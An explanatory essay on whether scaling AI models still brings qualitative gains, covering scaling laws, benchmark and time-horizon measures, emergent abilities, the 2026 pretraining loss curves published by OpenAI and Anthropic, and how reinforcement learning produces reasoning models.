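# Does Scaling AI Models Still Yield Qualitative Gains, or Only Marginal Ones at Rising Inference Cost?

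## What scaling means and what would count as a qualitative gain

Scaling an AI model means spending more computing power ("compute") on it. For most of the history of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, more compute has brought better models. Since 2024 people have disputed whether it still brings gains that matter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the optimistic case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully in written steps, and the models of 2026 have produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. He says nobody could tell beforehand which ability would arrive at which stage. Others see small gains at growing expense. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI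 Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed to growing evidence that the usual way of scaling "may be hitting a wall", with companies turning to models that compute for longer over each answer. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026), the lead on one broad capability index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the jumps between leaders have come faster but have been smaller than GPT-4's.

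Some of this dispute is about facts. A good deal of it comes from people meaning different things by "scaling" and by "new".

### Three ways to spend compute

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often part of a word, and companies charge for the use of a model by the token. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest phase of training, developers run a huge body of text and code through the model and adjust it to predict each next token better. *The sample efficiency black hole*, a 2026 essay, puts the training data of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A person hears and reads about 200 million by adulthood. Developers judge how well pretraining has gone by the pretraining loss, the average error of the model's predictions on text it has not seen.

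Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and developers adjust the model towards whatever scored well. *The sample efficiency black hole* treats RL as a way of using compute to produce data. The model makes a very large number of attempts, the checker picks out the good ones, and the model learns to reproduce them. One common recipe needs hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) describes this as the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. If the model never reaches a correct answer, however, there is nothing to reinforce. Pachocki goes further and describes pretraining as the step that creates abilities and RL as one of several techniques that draw them out.

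Inference is running the finished model to produce output. For years, models produced an answer in one quick pass. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, o1-preview and o1-mini, companies have also sold models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Companies can now use more compute for inference too, either on longer reasoning or on several attempts at the same problem.

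A company pays for training once and for inference at every use. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a model costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent to produce. After 10 billion answers, the company has spent $100 million on inference, and training works out at one cent per answer. After 100 billion answers, training works out at a tenth of a cent per answer, while inference has cost $1 billion. If a successor gets better results by writing ten times as many tokens per answer, each answer costs ten cents, however many the company serves. Two models with the same score can therefore differ greatly in what they cost to run, depending on whether their gains came from training or from extra inference.

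### Three senses of "qualitative gain"

In the strictest sense, a qualitative gain is the ability to do a task that no earlier model could do at any budget. Budget matters because money buys repeated attempts. If an older model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and a program can check the answers, then a hundred attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one success. A newer model that solves the problem on its first attempt is cheaper and more reliable, but it doesn't have a new ability. The ability would be new if the older model's true success rate were zero, but that is hard to establish because a hundred failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 3%.

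People also use the phrase for a break above trend, when some measure starts to rise faster than it used to. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, tests for a break by fitting eight candidate curves to the scores up to a given date, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, and comparing how well each one predicts the scores of the following months. If a line with a bend in it, or an accelerating curve, predicts better than the straight line, that is evidence of a break. A company that splits one improvement into several launches will seem to move faster, so the researchers repeat the analysis with values interpolated between releases. Even a clear break wouldn't show what caused it. Heavier RL, more inference compute and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within the same few months, as Epoch AI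 notes, so a trend line can't separate their effects.

A gain can also be qualitative in the sense that users notice it without a benchmark. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the usual example of a model without such a gain. The newsletter essay *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) was drafted before the launch and reports that none of its points needed changing afterwards, which "says something about how uneventful GPT-5 is". This sense is the easiest to apply, but it also depends the most on the user. Someone who uses a model to draft letters may see no change in a release that transforms a mathematician's work.

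A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so optimists and sceptics can both cite the same model. Suppose a company's yearly models have scored 100, 110 and 120 on some broad index. Its next model, Heron, scores 125 where the trend pointed to 130, but it finds a kind of flaw in chip designs that its predecessors never found in any number of tries. Heron has a new ability, but it is below trend and most of its users can't tell it from last year's model. Suppose the company had instead released Plover, which scores 140 because it does in one attempt what its predecessors managed in one attempt out of twenty. Plover is well above trend, and users notice at once that they no longer have to check and retry. Yet the old model could have done everything Plover does, given enough attempts and a good checker.

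### Why a percentage point has no fixed size

Most evidence about models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A benchmark distinguishes between models only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for them. Two models that both score 0%, or both score close to 100%, may differ greatly in ability. The usable range of scores is often narrower than 0 to 100%, because guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the questions can hold even a perfect model below 100%. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that top models' scores cluster near the maximum.

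A chart of one benchmark therefore flattens near the top even if the models are still improving. The system card (the safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview, the 2026 model people most often cite as a leap, reports that Anthropic's recent models had all passed the top human thresholds on the company's own automated research tasks. Anthropic had stopped reporting tasks scored from 0 to 1 because they no longer distinguished one generation of models from the next.

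A gain in percentage points is just as hard to interpret, because its importance depends on the starting score. Going from 50% to 51% accuracy removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half the remaining errors. The second could be by far the larger improvement for a job where a person has to catch each error.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. It borrows from item response theory, the statistics that exam designers use to estimate a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time, from nothing but a table of who got what right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability $C$, and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and assumed that

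$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha (C - D))$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and further units take it to 88%, 95% and 98%. The same step in capability is worth 23 points in the middle of the benchmark and 3 near the top. The slope sets how quickly a benchmark goes from too hard to too easy.

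A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as a chain of other models links the tests they took. Ordinary item response theory analyzes each question separately, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score, which is far easier to collect.

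The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, like those of Celsius. Epoch AI sets the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 14 points a year once reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 scored 0.14 units above o3, an OpenAI model released about four months earlier. That gain equals about three months of progress at the long-run pace of 0.55 units a year, so GPT-5 was not far off trend on this measure, even though its launch struck a close observer as uneventful.

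The index has the weaknesses of its benchmarks and also relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model, which works badly for some models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The equal spacing of the units also depends on the choice of S-curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well but stretch some gaps and shrink others, so the index is better for ranking models than for comparing the sizes of two jumps.

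Anthropic computes its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), by applying Epoch's method to a combination of Epoch's public data and its own private results. The combined data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few models and few benchmarks appear in both sets, so the two are only weakly linked, and Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. To look for a change in the rate of progress, Anthropic fits one line to its leading models up to a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means that progress has sped up. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could raise or lower a particular model's score. Most of the benchmarks are below Mythos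 Preview's level, so its score has wide error bars. Outsiders can't rerun the AECI because most of its benchmarks are private.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long skilled humans take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds on 90% of 15-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks would have a time horizon of two hours.

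A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster. It also doesn't mean that the model can take over any two-hour job, because the tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and the human times are those of a newcomer with no background in the project. Horizons also vary widely between fields. A METR (2026) note on the method's limitations, written by one of its main authors, put them 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software.

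Time horizon estimates are imprecise, and they become less precise as models improve. For Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 Anthropic model, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The suite had too few long tasks for a precise estimate, which is another form of the ceiling problem. By May 2026 METR was marking any measurement above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described such capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. A difference of 10 or 20% between two models therefore means very little, and a change in the horizon's doubling time over several years and many models is much better evidence.

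The best ECI scores have risen in roughly a straight line, while time horizons have curved steeply upward. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures for models that had both, and found that a model's capability score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well ($R^2 = 0.85$, where 1 would be a perfect fit). In their fitted formula, one unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies it more than sevenfold every year. The same models, improving at the same rate, may therefore seem to make incremental progress on one chart and explosive progress on the other.

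## How pretraining returns diminish and what the loss curves of 2026 show

Pretraining has had diminishing returns for as long as anyone has measured them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models across a wide range of sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), training text or compute. Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic, and both come back into this story in 2026. A common way to write the law for compute is

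$$L(C) = L_\infty + k\,C^{-a}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The other term is the reducible loss. The constant $k$ sets its size, and the exponent $a$ sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

With an exponent of 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.1}$, or about 0.79, a cut of 21%. A reducible loss of 1 therefore falls to 0.79, then 0.63, then 0.50. If the starting run cost $10 million (an invented figure), those three steps would cost $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, and reduce the loss by 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13. Halving the reducible loss takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the compute.

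Researchers have disagreed about the exponent. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues got about 0.05, fitted to the whole loss with no floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind got a better figure in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and fitted

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Compute is roughly $6ND$, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against text. Under the best trade, the two fractions shrink together as the budget grows, and the reducible loss falls with an exponent of $0.34 \times 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28)$, or about 0.15.

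| Exponent | Cut from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, whole loss) | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.10 (a round middle value) | 21% | 1,024 times |
| 0.15 (Hoffmann and colleagues, reducible loss) | 29% | about 100 times |

Even the most favourable row shows only a small improvement in total loss. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Only 0.25 of that is reducible. Ten times the compute, split evenly between more parameters and more text, would bring the total to about 1.87, an improvement of less than 4%.

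Diminishing returns in loss can't be what changed in 2024. OpenAI's researchers knew the scaling law before the company released GPT-3, and the company spent the money anyway.

Chinchilla also showed that loss can fall without extra compute. DeepMind's earlier Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, in line with the advice of the time to grow models much faster than their training text. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text with about the same compute, and it beat Gopher on nearly everything the researchers tried. A better method lowers the whole loss curve, so someone who sees only the losses of successive models can't tell whether an improvement came from a better method or a bigger run.

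### What a small fall in loss can buy

The loss is an average over single tokens, but small differences in it compound over the long outputs that models are useful for. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 40% on (geometric) average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. Over a 200-token piece of code, that difference of 0.15 per token adds up to 30, so the better model gives the actual text a probability $e^{30}$ (about ten trillion) times higher. That number overstates the practical gap, because a model doesn't need to reproduce a given text word for word, but errors compound in the same way. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 100-step job without a mistake 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right does so 90% of the time.

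Average loss also doesn't show where a model improved. Most tokens in a page of code are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a variable name that has already appeared. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on understanding what the program does. A model that raises its probability for those tokens from 10% to 90% has learned something important, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.022. Another model could get the same reduction from slightly better guesses about spacing. This is why abilities improve so irregularly as loss falls, and why nobody has a formula for working out what a model can do from its loss.

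### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They plotted scores against training compute for several families of models. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed near chance and then rose sharply. On three-digit addition and subtraction, for example, the versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until the one with 13 billion parameters.

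Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump usually came from the scoring. Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and a model earns credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the full answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 70% per digit it succeeds 3% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady improvement per digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score.

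"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparently sudden gains in ability come from how answers are scored. Rescoring the arithmetic answers of GPT-3-family models with partial credit turned the sudden jump into a gradual improvement. When the smaller models were tested on many more questions, their accuracy turned out to be slightly above chance where it had looked like zero. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

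If they are right, many emergent abilities weren't strictly new, since the older models already succeeded at a very low rate. But a low success rate is often useless in practice. One false step invalidates a proof, and most jobs have no easy way to check which attempts are correct. So the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters to users, even if the smooth one is better for forecasting.

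The scoring argument doesn't explain every case either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss and found tasks where models stayed at random guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth metrics. Some thresholds may therefore be real, but these results don't show where the next one is.

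### The wall of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024 the argument turned to unreleased models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, is a good record of the evidence at the time. Over the previous year, the leading developers had released small models that did surprisingly well, but no large ones that were dramatically better. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus, its largest model of that generation, for later in the year, and then removed the promise from its website. Google hadn't released a new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra a year before. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming Gemini model was falling short of Google's expectations. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was much smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

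The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a different account. It reported that Claude 3.5 Opus had finished training and improved in line with scaling laws, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data and score outputs for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prices make this plausible. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its older large model, Claude 3 Opus, and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As Understanding AI pointed out, a company that can transfer most of a large model's ability to a smaller one has little reason to sell the large one.

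These accounts are compatible. A training run can match the scaling law's prediction and still disappoint people who expected an improvement as large as GPT-4's, because the law predicts only a small fall in loss.

Several slogans of the pessimistic reading come from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in May 2024 to start his own company. In November 2024 he told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that the field was back in an age of discovery. A month later, at the NeurIPS conference, he said that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, since compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. A year after that, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he dated the age of scaling to 2020–2025 instead and said he didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. On the power law with an exponent of 0.1, a hundredfold increase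 removes about 37% of the reducible loss. The law can't confirm or refute his view, because the link between loss and abilities is irregular.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers $150 per million output tokens, fifteen times the price of GPT-4o, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users that the model wouldn't "crush benchmarks". Some people liked its writing and how it felt to talk to, but cheaper reasoning models beat it at mathematics and coding. In April OpenAI announced that it would stop offering the model to developers that summer.

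Loss figures that came out later put GPT-4.5 at 0.876 on OpenAI's internal test, against 0.904 for GPT-4o. This drop of 0.028 is about a third of the 0.08 drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The reporting about Orion was therefore about right on the size of the step, but anyone who took it to mean that pretraining had stopped working was wrong.

### The shortage of text

Calculations support Sutskever's point that there is only one internet. Under the Chinchilla recipe, text and parameters each grow with roughly the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute requires about ten times the text. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, though the true figure could be about three times higher or lower. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if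 training sets kept growing as fast as they were then. Frontier training sets already contain tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is in or near the range of that estimate.

Developers can respond by getting more out of each token. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much this had helped. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (the architecture, training settings and so on) and a public body of training text. Then they trained models on many combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, at several levels of compute. They couldn't compare the models by loss, since the models had learned from different text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of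 3.7. If the two factors multiply, six years of public progress were worth about 44 times the compute.

The experiment's largest runs used only $10^{19}$ operations (FLOP), about a ten-millionth of the $10^{26}$ that people associate with frontier training. A small run needs little text, so it can keep only the best, while a frontier run that filters just as strictly may not have enough left. The figure of 12 is evidence that selecting and cleaning text can help a lot, but it may be too high for the largest models. Developers also use other models to generate training text, as SemiAnalysis reported of Anthropic.

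### OpenAI's loss curve

The most useful number for this argument was not public until November 22, 2026, when Pachocki published it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It is the log-perplexity, or loss, of each base model (the model as it is after pretraining) on a fixed set of code that OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of training. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, a loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of $e^{0.91}$, or about 2.5, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

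In the post on OpenAI's site, Pachocki gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The more exact values below for later models come from Kaplan's reply, as reported by the Chinese technology outlets IT之家 (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, 2026) and 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

| OpenAI model | Year | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
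| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.1 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |

The loss stayed nearly flat for a long stretch, falling by 0.008 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI blogger thezvi (2026) agrees that the measure is a good candidate for tracking progress. He reads the graph as showing that the base model of GPT-5.2 was hardly better than that of GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from work after pretraining, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

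*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two joined line segments to OpenAI's 13 models. The fit excludes the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because the later segment covers well under a year. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times, and even the low end is clearly faster than the earlier trend.

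The compute normally needed to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the floor, which is the loss due to the inherent unpredictability of the test data. Nobody knows the floor, including OpenAI, according to Pachocki. If the scaling exponent is 0.1, the fall would normally take 6 times the compute with a floor of zero, 95 times with a floor of 0.5, and about 750 times with a floor of 0.6.

The unknown floor also makes the future of the loss curve hard to interpret. Pachocki expects progress in loss to seem slower as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. He may well be right, but a flattening curve would then fit both the view that pretraining's gains are running out and the view that pretraining is about to become more powerful than ever. Only tests of what the models can do could distinguish the two.

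### Whether the fall is real

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about the economics of AI scaling, worries that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but grants it's possible, and says that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

The small test set makes any single loss an uncertain estimate of how well a model predicts code in general, but it matters less for comparing models. Every model was tested on the same text, so a hard passage was hard for all of them, and the differences between their losses are much steadier than the losses themselves. The comparison could still be biased, because all the text is one company's code, with its own style and libraries. If later training data included more code like it, the later models would predict the test set better without being better at much else.

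According to thezvi, the graph may also not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and loss is averaged per token, so it depends on how the text is cut. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens and GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91, for a total of 227.5. If the new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and cuts the same passage into 240 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.95. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of about 5%, but without the correction it looks like less than 1%.

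The tokenizer switch could make the years after GPT-4 look flatter than they were, but it can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again, in the other direction.

Microsoft provided the best outside check. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said OpenAI had let the company test Microsoft's base model, MAI-2, on the same held-out set. MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the results are directly comparable. Its loss was 0.819, which Suleyman put in the same region as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is far below the 0.90 where OpenAI's loss had stayed for years, so the fall is less likely to be a peculiarity of how OpenAI trains or scores its own models. The result doesn't remove the worry about using code as a yardstick, since both companies care a great deal about code. For wider comparisons, Suleyman suggested measuring bits per byte of text, which doesn't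 depend on the tokenizer.

Pachocki concedes that the choice of test data affects the results. He reported the code figures because OpenAI relies on them most to judge its pretraining, but he left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes code a poor guide to their general ability.

### Anthropic's loss curve

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own curve. The figures below are from the account in 机器之心.

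| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
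| Unreleased models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

Anthropic's numbers are about a third of OpenAI's, but the test data differ, so only the shape of each curve is informative, and the gap doesn't show which company has the better models.

机器之心 describes Anthropic's loss curve as steepening sharply in 2026, but whether it did depends on which models are counted. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. But this comparison uses Mythos Preview's release date and the date on which the November model existed inside the company, which makes the recent pace look faster. Among released models only, the loss fell by 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, or between 0.02 and 0.03 a year,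 which is at most modestly faster than before.

Anthropic's curve therefore shows either a mild acceleration or almost none, while OpenAI's shows a sevenfold one. If something had changed for the whole industry in February 2026, such as AI systems taking over pretraining research, the two curves would probably have bent by more similar amounts.

### Better methods or more compute

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's kink, which gw thinks METR should have included among its hypotheses. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI would then have had both unused methods and unused compute, which it applied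 in a few quick steps. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, and gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for such a run.

gw offers this as the hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim to know that it's true. Anthropic's gentler curve fits it fairly well, since a company without the same backlog would have had less catching up to do. It also has an implication for forecasts. A backlog can only be used up once, so the 0.156 a year would be a burst, and the curve should slow when the burst is over.

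Pachocki's explanation overlaps with gw's. In a footnote to the OpenAI post, he attributes most of the steep fall to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He doesn't say how much of the fall came from research and how much from compute.

At Anthropic, the balance seems to have shifted towards research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and that a large share of recent gains came from better algorithms. Kaplan goes further in 机器之心's account, arguing that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP if AI keeps making research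 more productive. He adds that compute is still perhaps a lab's most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it.

This would be a change from the past. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that, over roughly the decade to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance every 2 to 22 months. It also estimates that growth in compute contributed more to overall progress than better algorithms did.

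A fall in loss at constant compute shows that pretraining is still improving, but the gain comes from better methods rather than more compute. In the formula, better methods shrink the constant $k$ and leave the exponent unchanged. The next tenfold increase in compute will still remove about the same fraction of the reducible loss as it would have in 2020, and the price of that increase hasn't fallen. The loss curves of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that pretraining had hit a wall, but weak evidence about what a larger run would gain without better methods, because neither company has published the compute behind each point.

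Methods may also start to improve faster. Pachocki thinks 2027 could bring a wave of basic advances in pretraining like the one he has just seen in mathematics. He argues that the field has often missed simple insights for years, and that models are now good enough to find some of them. He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, which weakens his case considerably, because even a well-designed experiment takes compute and time.

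### What the faster fall has bought

Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once losses fell below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects more new abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to that range in about two to four months, which would be early 2027.

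thezvi accepts the account of the mathematics and questions the inference. Everything about the models was improving over the same period, so the fact that the loss and the results moved together doesn't show that one caused the other. The objection is a good one. The model at 0.76 differed from its predecessors in more than its loss, and the flat years before had already shown that ability can rise a long way while the loss stays put. Pachocki's thresholds are also ones he drew after the abilities had appeared. The window at 0.68 to 0.70 is a better test, because he named it in advance, although without saying which abilities to look for he has made it an easy one to pass.

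In METR's analysis, as 机器之心 reports it, the ECI did not speed up nearly as much as the loss improved, although a sevenfold acceleration in loss should show up in broad capability measures if lower loss brings more ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR put forward on December 5. Models differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens. A model that gains a lot from long reasoning can match one with better pretraining that gains less from it, so an index built from final scores would miss much of the improvement in pretraining.

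METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a research note that had less review than its usual reports. One way to check it is to see whether the improvement shows up when models have to answer without reasoning at length. There is some sign that it does. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that the range of tasks its models can do without writing out their reasoning has grown as the loss has fallen.

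## What reinforcement learning adds without a better pretrained model

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and o3, the period in which the company built its first reasoning models. Most of those models' new ability came from reinforcement learning, and their outputs were much longer than those of earlier models.

### How RL makes a reasoning model

RL works on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding jobs with tests, because a model picks its tokens partly at random, so some of its many attempts at a task succeed and others fail. Each round of training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, and the next round starts from the adjusted model. In the simplest version, the adjustment for an attempt $y$ at a problem $x$ is proportional to

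$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the model's usual success rate on that problem. The rest of the expression is the direction of change in the model's parameters $\theta$ that makes that attempt more likely. A success changes the parameters much more on a problem the model nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves.

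Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Suppose (with invented figures) that a model checks its work in 10% of its attempts, and that those attempts succeed 60% of the time, against 16% for the rest. Its overall success rate is 20%, but 29% of its successful attempts include checking. If each round of training makes the model imitate its own successes exactly, it will check its work in 29% of attempts after one round, 61% after two, and 85% after three. By then it solves 54% of the problems. It has learned to do routinely what it used to do occasionally, without learning any new mathematics. Its answers are also longer, because checking takes tokens.

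In the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 work, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps, although nobody was trying to make responses longer.

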